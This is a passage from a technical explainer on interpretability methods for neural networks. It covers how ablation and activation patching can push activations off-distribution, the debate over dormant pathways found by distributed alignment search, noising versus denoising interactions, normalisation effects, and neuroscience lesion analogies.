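The edited state is closer to the average than the natural one is, but it is off the line, and the other three measures all detect this. Earth mover's distance is undefined for a single state, but if the researcher makes the same edit on every input, the first neuron moves by 2.5 on average and the distance is about 2.5.

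### How far common interventions stray

The earlier proof by Grant and colleagues showed that resampling one coordinate can move a point out of a disc of radius r, to a distance of r√2 from the centre. They also prove that swapping coordinates between natural points always produces a natural point only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. A convex set (one with no holes or dents) that meets this condition must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

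The proof concerns single coordinates, but the same reasoning applies to whole heads, as it did to A and B in the toy network. Components that respond to the same text will usually vary together in this way. The proof establishes only that some swaps leave the natural set, not how many do or how far outside it they land.

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence, the gap between edited and natural activations, for three methods.

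| Method | What the network receives in place of the activation | Is it an ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | The activation plus the difference between its averages under two conditions | No, because the original activation remains in the sum |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | An approximation of the activation, built from learned features | No, because the aim is to keep the activation's information |
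| Boundless distributed alignment search | The activation with a learned part of it taken from another prompt | Yes, it is resample ablation of part of an activation |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions in the activation so that swapping the part along those directions changes the output as if one chosen variable had changed, such as which of two names comes first. Boundless DAS also learns how many directions to use.

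The first two tests used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's earlier Llama. For all three methods, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods invalid. They did not test zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling of a whole component, so their measurements are only indirect evidence about these forms of ablation.

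### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations. Changing (3, 1) to (2, 2) doesn't affect that layer, even if (2, 2) never occurs naturally. This is common in transformers. An MLP block in GPT-2 small reduces 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so the activations can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the block's output.

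Divergence can also be harmless when the later computation isn't linear. Suppose later layers respond only to whether an activation is positive, and it is 2 on some inputs and 5 on others. Replacing the 2 with a 5 may produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign does.

Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. An edit that doesn't change the network's output does no harm to a claim about that output, but it may change activations in the layers in between and so undermine a claim about how those layers work.

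Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after an edit. Grant and colleagues built a small network to illustrate this. Three units feed a score, and the network answers A if the score is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. Grant and colleagues subtracted the average class B activation from the average class A activation and added the difference to class B activations, which should make the network answer A.

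| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works on both kinds of class B input, since both scores become positive. But for the first kind, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input of either class. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the edit had reproduced what the network does with class A inputs.

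Resample ablation can go wrong in a similar way. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y determines the answer. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. If the researcher runs the network on the first input and takes h₂ alone from the second, the state is (1, 3, 1, 1) and y is −1. The output is exactly what the second input gives, so h₂ appears to carry the information that decides the answer. Resampling h₁ and h₂ together would leave y at 1. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in trained networks, though it could happen where a layer's inputs vary in only a few ways.

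A pathway can also become active but change the answer only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the three-unit network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the edit, the network still answers A while the context number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it answers C, which it never does on natural inputs with the same context. They call this a dormant behavioural change. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would miss it, and no one can test every context.

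### A training penalty on divergence

DAS learns which part of an activation to swap, so it can be trained to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to its training. For each swap, they averaged natural activations from inputs on which the relevant variables already had the values the swap should produce. The penalty grows as the edited activation moves away from this average or points in a different direction.

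In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the intended answer. Another experiment trained directions for a small network that sorts synthetic data into ten classes, using a version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions. The earth mover's distance in those directions was 0.007 with the penalty alone and 0.032 with ordinary DAS training, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The penalty gave better results when the directions were trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 trained sets of directions, larger divergence went with lower accuracy on the new classes.

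The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Its target is an average, which may be unnatural if the activations form clusters. It also applies only to methods that involve training. Zero, mean and resample ablation have no directions to learn, so a researcher can change only the replacement value.

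### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a hidden pathway of this type two years earlier. They studied swaps along a single direction of an activation, which leave the rest of it unchanged. Their toy network takes a number x and has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ carries it. h₁ is called disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. h₂ is called dormant because it is 0 on every natural input, although changing it would change the output.

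We now run the model on an input of 1, but replace the value along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally with its value for an input of 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and 0 in h₂, so the swap adds half of that difference, 2, to each unit and changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced x with 5, although h₃ hasn't changed. Resampling the whole hidden layer would insert (5, 0, 5), which leaves h₂ at 0.

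Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used DAS to search the neurons of an MLP block for a direction that represents which name comes first. The block sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

| What they swapped between prompts | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
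|---|---|---|
| All the block's neuron activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the block's output depends on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| A direction trained in the residual stream instead | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Swapping the whole block raised the logit difference slightly, while swapping one direction within it removed almost half. If the block carried the order of the names, swapping all of it should have reduced the logit difference too. Most of the direction's effect also depended on the part that the output matrix maps to zero, as in the toy network.

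Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Wu and Geiger had helped to develop DAS. They and their colleagues see such directions as facts about how networks arrange information, which a good method should discover. They compare the toy network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, neither more real than the other. Makelov and colleagues had already accepted part of this, noting that rotating the toy network's hidden units would swap the roles of the genuine and misleading directions, so the distinction is artificial there. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

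Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. The test removes the part of a direction that the later weights map to zero and checks whether the remaining part has the same effect. For the direction of h₃ alone, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the h₃ direction even though it is genuine.

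Their calculation, though, leaves out the rescaling of the remaining vector to length 1, which they mention is part of the code of Makelov and colleagues. Rescaling closes the gap, although they expect it to widen the gap. The effect of a swap is proportional to the square of the vector's length, which is 0.2 here, so rescaling multiplies the effect by 5, from 0.8 to 4. The output becomes 5, and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

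Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 small gets the task right more than 90% of the time, but the trained direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they treat as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters, and three of them together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may fit only that pair.

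Both sides agree that swapping activations along one direction can change a model's output through a route that natural inputs do not use. They disagree about how often this happens in real models and what it means. The experiments couldn't show how often, because no one knew for certain which mechanism the model used.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four real models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two main tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

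A planted unit reads one direction of the input to a later MLP block. It outputs 0 unless the value in that direction exceeds the highest value on any of the test prompts by some margin. The units therefore do nothing on the test prompts, and the model behaves as before. Each setup had 24 such units, in one of four arrangements:

- Silent: new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijack: units that drive one existing neuron.
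- Distributed: units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: units that drive 128 existing neurons, with a limit that keeps each neuron inside its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, each at one layer and token position. These included full replacement with the value from another prompt, mean-difference patching, and several versions of DAS. An intervention counted as successful if the model gave the answer that fitted the other prompt. They then switched off the planted units and repeated the intervention. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

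They could then test whether distance separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes look more natural than the genuine ones. The table gives the range of scores across models and arrangements.

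| Measure | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Distance outside the local principal components | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Clamping test, silent, hijack and distributed pathways | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Clamping test, in-range pathways | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and local principal components did worse than chance in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway favouring the expected answer lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Distance did better when the task was to find, among all interventions including failed ones, those in which planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. Local principal components scored 0.53 to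 0.84 on this task. Distance therefore carries some information about hidden pathways, but very little among successful interventions, which are the ones people cite as evidence.

They also tried a method that Grant and colleagues proposed. It takes the part of the edited activation outside the local principal components, adds it to natural activations, and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output barely changes. Its scores on the two tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

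*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library computes the Mahalanobis distance of each swapped activation. If the distance is large, the library labels the divergence harmless when the effect on the score is small and pernicious when the effect is large. The scores above show that Mahalanobis distance is unreliable for this purpose. A large effect isn't proof of a hidden pathway either, because an edit can ruin a model by removing a constant that it needs, as zeroing the massive entries in LLaMA2-7B probably does.

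### Clamping the later layers

The clamping test from Liu and Chen measures what happens after the edit instead of the edit itself. It has three steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into its range for the answer that the intervention produced.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference between the two answers disappears.

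The score is the drop in logit difference caused by clamping, divided by the typical logit difference on natural prompts. Suppose the typical difference is 4. After an intervention, the logit for "she" is 3 higher than the logit for "he", but with clamping it is 1 lower. The drop is 4, so the score is 1. Divergence that has no effect on later neurons scores 0.

The test worked well for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because those pathways push individual neurons out of their natural ranges, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen describe the results as a sanity check. In-range pathways are harder for the test because clamping does little to neurons that are already inside their ranges. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small it scored 0.94 on the agreement task and 0.54 on the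 gender task. A variant that first moves later activations towards nearby natural ones reached 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models but only 0.48 on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Scores for individual setups also vary. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some scores changed by up to 0.21. They therefore report only averages over many setups. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it misses pathways that run through attention.

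Hidden pathways were much more of a problem for trained interventions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly through silent, hijack or distributed pathways. DAS training rewards any direction that produces the right answer, and the planted pathway was often the easiest. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all successes to under 5%. Zero, mean and resample ablation don't search for a direction, so they can activate a hidden pathway only by accident.

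### How common the problem is in ordinary models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, adding the indirect object task in GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical natural logit difference. In every model and task, the suspicious share was 0 for full replacement and at most 0.8% for mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

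A further experiment used a restricted version of DAS that cannot use the directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction that ordinary DAS finds. If the genuine signal lies only in these forbidden directions, any success must come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted version succeeded 2,232 times with one main direction forbidden, and none of the successes was suspicious. It probably succeeded because the genuine signal extends into directions that the restriction doesn't cover.

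Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When one or four main directions were forbidden, about 30% of its restricted successes were suspicious on the agreement task and 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these cases occurred at the last token position, where full replacement produced none. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because they can't confirm which mechanism the model normally uses, and clamping may overstate the dependence if later layers compensate for it.

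The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for silent, hijack and distributed pathways combined, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. An ordinary model could therefore rely on many unnatural combinations of in-range activations without raising the suspicious share.

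### What distance shows about each kind of ablation

None of these experiments applied zero or mean ablation to a component, so their implications for those methods are partly inference.

Zero ablation often moves activations far off-distribution. Training didn't shape how later layers respond to such activations, so a researcher can't assume that those layers behave as usual. But a large distance doesn't show that they misbehave, because the offset may lie in directions they ignore. Distance also doesn't measure how badly they misbehave, because in the toy network with the extra silent unit, the closer replacement value did more damage.

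The clamping test, which keeps later neurons within their natural ranges, could help show whether ablation damage comes from unusual activity in those neurons. If most of the damage disappears under clamping, it probably came from that activity. In the toy network, setting A to 4 gives an error of 9.25, and holding the silent unit at its natural value of 0 would reduce that to 0.25. The error from setting A to 0 would stay at 4.25 because it comes from the lost constant.

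Whether mean ablation looks off-distribution can depend on the distance measure. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the average of the natural activations, so if the researcher uses the same reference distribution to compute the mean and the distance, the mean always scores exactly 0. This holds even when the mean falls in a gap between clusters. The average of the seven days on the circle also scores 0, although every natural activation is 10 away from it. Nearest-neighbour distance would reveal the gap.

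Resample ablation of a whole component replaces its activation with one from a real run, so the new activation looks natural if the researcher measures only that component. Its nearest-neighbour distance is 0 whenever the sample includes that run. Any conflict with other components appears only when the researcher measures them together. In the first toy network, the pair A = 5 and B = −1 is 2 away from the nearest natural pair. For the same reason, measuring the residual stream after a transformer head's layer is more informative than measuring the head alone.

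Full replacement is the closest of Liu and Chen's interventions to paired resampling, and it produced no suspicious successes in unmodified models. However, it replaced the whole residual stream at one position, including the output of every earlier component there. Resampling a single head leaves the other heads' outputs from the original prompt in the stream, which can create conflicts that full replacement would not. The resulting states combine values that are individually ordinary. If later neurons also stay within their usual ranges, the clamping test will probably miss the problem, as it did with most of the in-range pathways.

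## How an ablation depends on the rest of the network

When a researcher resamples one head, the residual stream still carries the other components' contributions from the original prompt, and the later layers compute from the mixture. The change in the output therefore also depends on those components. Woodward allows for this by defining every effect relative to background circumstances, and Craver adds that these should be the conditions relevant to the explanation.

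For a single head, the background conditions are everything that reaches the later layers without passing through that head. The residual stream from earlier layers goes around the head, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs to the stream as usual. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass.

### Normalisation rescales every other contribution

Normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, so removing a head's vector rescales everything else in the stream, as in the mean-ablation example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequences for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where only the final normalisation step reads a head's output. If S is the divisor in the unmodified run and S′ is the divisor after the ablation, then

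change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

where the head's contribution is the amount its vector adds to the logit of the correct token.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Ablating the head removes that contribution and shortens the stream, so S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the lost contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half the head's contribution. With the same rescaling, ablating a head that contributed 0.2 would raise the logit by about 0.1.

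The same formula applies to the difference between two logits. If the logit difference is 4 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the rescaling adds back only 0.08, and the difference falls by 0.43. Normalisation therefore distorts the logit difference less than it distorts a single token's logit, as long as the difference is smaller than that logit.

Ablation usually reduces the norm of the residual stream because components tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M over a million tokens and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The LayerNorm divisor fell on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so other heads may show it less. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the logit of the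 correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token.

Normalisation also acts before every attention layer and MLP block. In models like GPT-2, a layer's MLP block reads the residual stream after the layer's heads have written to it. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that removing a head's contribution generally changes what the MLP block in the same layer computes, even if the researcher doesn't ablate the block. Removing the block's contribution doesn't affect the head, which has already run.

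Khemais then tested 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. A model that adds the effects of a head and its MLP block predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately the more the two interacted (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

A researcher can avoid the rescaling by saving the divisors from the unmodified run and reusing them in the ablated run, much as Olsson and colleagues reused attention patterns. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this made it easier to identify heads that take over after an ablation. But a network without the head would rescale its stream, so reusing the divisors is better for studying what the head contributed than for studying how the network would perform without it.

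### Replacing a whole output or a single connection

The ablations described so far replace a component's output for every later component that reads it. A researcher can also ablate a single connection, by changing what one chosen reader receives:

input to the chosen reader = stream − a + ã

A researcher can replace a component's output for only one of the later components that read it, and all the others receive the original stream. On the Mary-and-John prompt, for example, replacing an S-Inhibition Head's output for only one Name Mover Head might make that Name Mover Head attend to "John", while the MLP blocks and the other heads would still receive the original signal.

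The two kinds of ablation can give very different results. Suppose a head A outputs 2, a later component C outputs −A/2, and the answer is A + C. The answer is normally 2 − 1 = 1.

| What the researcher sets to zero | A as the answer reads it | C | Answer | Fall in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, for every reader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the connection from A to the answer | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
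| Only the connection from A to C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The head supports the answer along one connection and opposes it along the other. Ablating the whole component gives only the net effect.

Rushing and Nanda measured the gap between the two methods in trained models. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct token's logit through its direct connection to the output. They resampled a head for every later component that reads it, then compared the change in its direct effect with the change in the logit. For example, if resampling lowers the direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They call this self-repair and estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of it.

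"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was irregular. In Pythia-410M, the amount varied widely from token to token for the same head. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that hardly predicted the effect of ablating them. On some tokens, the model predicted better with the head ablated.

One component can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect a third, without the first affecting the third. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, ablating a head can leave the answer unchanged even if that head affects a later head's output and the later head affects the answer.

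Ablating a connection fits Woodward's conditions if X is the input that one later component receives from the head, because the edit then reaches the answer only through that component. However, it creates a state that no prompt produces, in which two components receive different outputs from the same head. Neither ablating a connection nor ablating the whole head is correct in general, but the choice can change a circuit's score, so researchers should report which one they used.

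### Two directions of swapping

Resample ablation usually inserts an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt, a method called noising. Denoising does the reverse, inserting the normal activation into a run on the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two methods measure different quantities, although both seem to measure how much a component matters.

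Let M be the component's activation and B its bypass. Write Y(1, 1) for the output when both come from the normal prompt, Y(0, 1) when only M comes from the altered prompt, and so on. Then:

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when its bypass changes. Three small networks illustrate this. In each, M and B are both 1 on the normal prompt and both 0 on the altered one.

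| Output | Y(1, 1) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (M + B) ÷ 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In the product network, M works only if B is also present. Removing M from the normal run destroys the output, but adding M to the altered run has no effect because B is missing. In the maximum network, either one is enough. Removing M from the normal run does no damage because B still supplies the 1, and only denoising, which adds M to the altered run, shows that M could have supplied it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that methods which change one component at a time will systematically miss causes like these.

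A similar case occurs in the primate brain, where the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to the review *Methods matter*, permanent damage to either causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

Two experiments can disagree even when the components don't interact. Khemais proves that inserting an activation from another prompt measures a contrast between the two prompts, while deleting a component measures its absolute contribution on one prompt. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Each component outputs +2 on the normal prompt and −1 on the altered one, so the totals are 4 and −2. Inserting one normal output into the altered run gives 2 − 1 = 1, which flips the answer. Zeroing one component in the altered run gives −1, which leaves the answer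 unchanged. The interaction is 0 because the network only adds, so the results differ only because of the replacement value.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in M) × (change in B) × (greatest curvature)

The changes are the distances that the component's output and its bypass move between the two prompts. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response departs from a straight line, and the limit uses its greatest value over the states between the four runs. For M × B, the curvature and both changes are 1, so the limit is 1, which equals the interaction in the table. If the altered prompt moved M and B only from 1 to ½, the interaction would be ½ × ½ = ¼. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is 0 however large the changes are.

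The bound implies that the effects of noising and denoising should agree more closely when the altered prompt is similar to the normal one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and correlated the two rankings.

| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
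| Indirect object | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names (ABC) | 0.509 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |

For the indirect object task with ABC prompts, the correlation between heads' noising and denoising scores fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The two methods would therefore give nearly unrelated lists of important heads from the same prompts.

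Individual heads in GPT-2 small show why. These are the average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the altered prompt in each pair is an ABC prompt.

| Head | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Name Mover Head (layer 9, head 9) | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| An S-Inhibition Head (layer 7, head 9) | 0.99 | 0.20 | +0.79 |
| A Duplicate Token Head (layer 3, head 0) | 0.54 | 0.00 | +0.54 |

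The Name Mover Head resembles M in the maximum network. Its output is enough to make the model favour "Mary" in a run on unrelated names, but removing it from a normal run has little effect. Another Name Mover Head ranks 2nd of 144 heads by denoising and 142nd by noising. The Duplicate Token Head resembles M in the product network, because its signal that a name has occurred twice can't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John" in a run that contains neither.

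Researchers often test their methods on transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known algorithms. Tracr keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, which mostly prevents interactions. Of 129 such networks, 99 had essentially no interactions. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when there are interactions in a trained model.

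### Ablating everything outside a circuit

A faithfulness test replaces most of the network at once, so it changes the background conditions far more than ablating one head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared three ablations of GPT-2 small. In each, they replaced heads' outputs at every position with the outputs from an ABC prompt.

| Heads ablated | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
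| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. But ablating them all lowers it less than ablating the circuit alone does, and this is true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. These heads therefore help the model choose "Mary" when the circuit is working and push it towards "John" when the circuit is missing.

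A circuit's score in an ablation test depends on how the network combines its output with the output of the other components. Let M be the circuit's output and B the output of its complement. If the network computes M × B, ablating the complement destroys the behaviour and the circuit scores 0%, even if M alone carries the information that decides the answer. If the network computes max(M, B), the circuit scores 100%, but ablating the circuit also preserves the behaviour, because the complement can produce it alone.

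In a real transformer, the components outside a circuit may supply a constant that the circuit's heads need, keep the normalisation divisor in its usual range, or add vectors that affect where those heads attend. A low faithfulness score might therefore mean that the circuit is missing a component, or that its components are all there but cannot work once ablation has altered the residual stream. A high score is more informative, because the circuit kept working despite the change, but it doesn't show that the network normally relies on the circuit.

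Mean ablation does not remove these dependencies. On the later-year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLP blocks with their averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Ablating the second block alone lowered the score by 0.374 and the third alone by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two separate drops. Resample ablation gave the same pattern.

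### Sudden and permanent silencing in songbirds

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence part of a brain. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) studied zebra finches, which learn a song when young and then repeat it with little variation. A brain region called HVC controls the timing of the song, and a smaller region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC.

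The experiments gave opposite verdicts on Nif:

- In five birds, they injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but the songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds.
- In five other birds, they destroyed Nif with a toxin. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were close to normal.

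Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. The activity dropped sharply at once, and some of the birds' first songs afterward were degraded. Both the activity and the song recovered over the next few days, and relearning through practice could not explain the recovery. In a computer model, HVC neurons that had lost Nif's input often failed to fire, and they recovered once their firing thresholds dropped.

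Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is permissive for singing, meaning that HVC needs Nif's activity to work but doesn't get essential information about the song from it. An instructive region would supply such information. Silencing the motor cortex of rats gave a similar result. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing badly disrupted this skill, although earlier work had shown that it survives permanent damage to the same area.

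Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this lesson to attention heads in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that the effect of an ablation depends on both the component and how the rest of the system responds to losing it. The closest earlier example is the neuron that becomes active only if a head adds its constant 4 to the neuron's input. Zeroing the head disables the neuron, just as silencing Nif disables HVC, even though the head carries no information. Mean ablation would supply the 4 and keep the neuron working.

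The comparison is limited because a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation. The network therefore has no equivalent of the birds' recovery, and every ablation is like a sudden silencing. Sudden changes aren't always harmful, though. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers aimed 200-millisecond pulses of light at Nif's connections to HVC while four birds sang, and found no significant change in the song.

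Permanent damage is also hard to interpret, because a recovered brain may work differently from the original. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that birds regained their song 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, although some HVC activity stayed abnormal. Retraining a network after removing a head would raise the same difficulty.

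### Is interaction an error?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard interactions as information about the mechanism, and they argue against the approach of treating them as a flaw in the measurement and trying to remove them.

Their best evidence is that removing interactions also removes parts of the circuit. With swapped names, interactions nearly vanish and the two rankings almost agree, but none of the circuit's four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of these heads ranks second when the altered prompts are ABC prompts. Ranking heads by the denoising effect on ABC prompts, which excludes the interaction, also drops eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information needed to detect it.

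Interactions can also help find heads that take over when others are ablated. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect with the three main Name Mover Heads present and again with them ablated, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the heads known to take over with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the unmodified network.

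The sign of an interaction doesn't show what kind of dependence produced it. Duplicate Token Heads have positive interactions with their bypass, and so do the circuit's Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right name. Ablating an S-Inhibition Head weakens both groups, which removes a benefit in the case of the Duplicate Token Heads and a harm in the case of the Negative Name Mover Heads. It was possible to interpret the signs because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles and had found, by ablating the Name Mover Heads together, which heads take over after an ablation. In a less familiar circuit, a researcher would have to do that work too, and GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads.

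The interaction also depends on states the network may never reach. The product, maximum and average networks all output 1 when M and B are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. If M and B always agree on natural inputs, the three networks behave identically on all of them. Their interactions differ (+1, −1 and 0) only because the researcher created states in which M and B disagree.

The interaction is still a true fact about what each network computes, so it isn't an error. Whether it helps explain behaviour on natural inputs depends on whether M and B ever vary separately on those inputs. If some ordinary prompts give M = 1 and B = 0, the product network outputs 0 on them and the maximum network outputs 1, so a researcher can check the interaction on those prompts without any ablation.

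## How the replacement value changes which components count as part of a circuit

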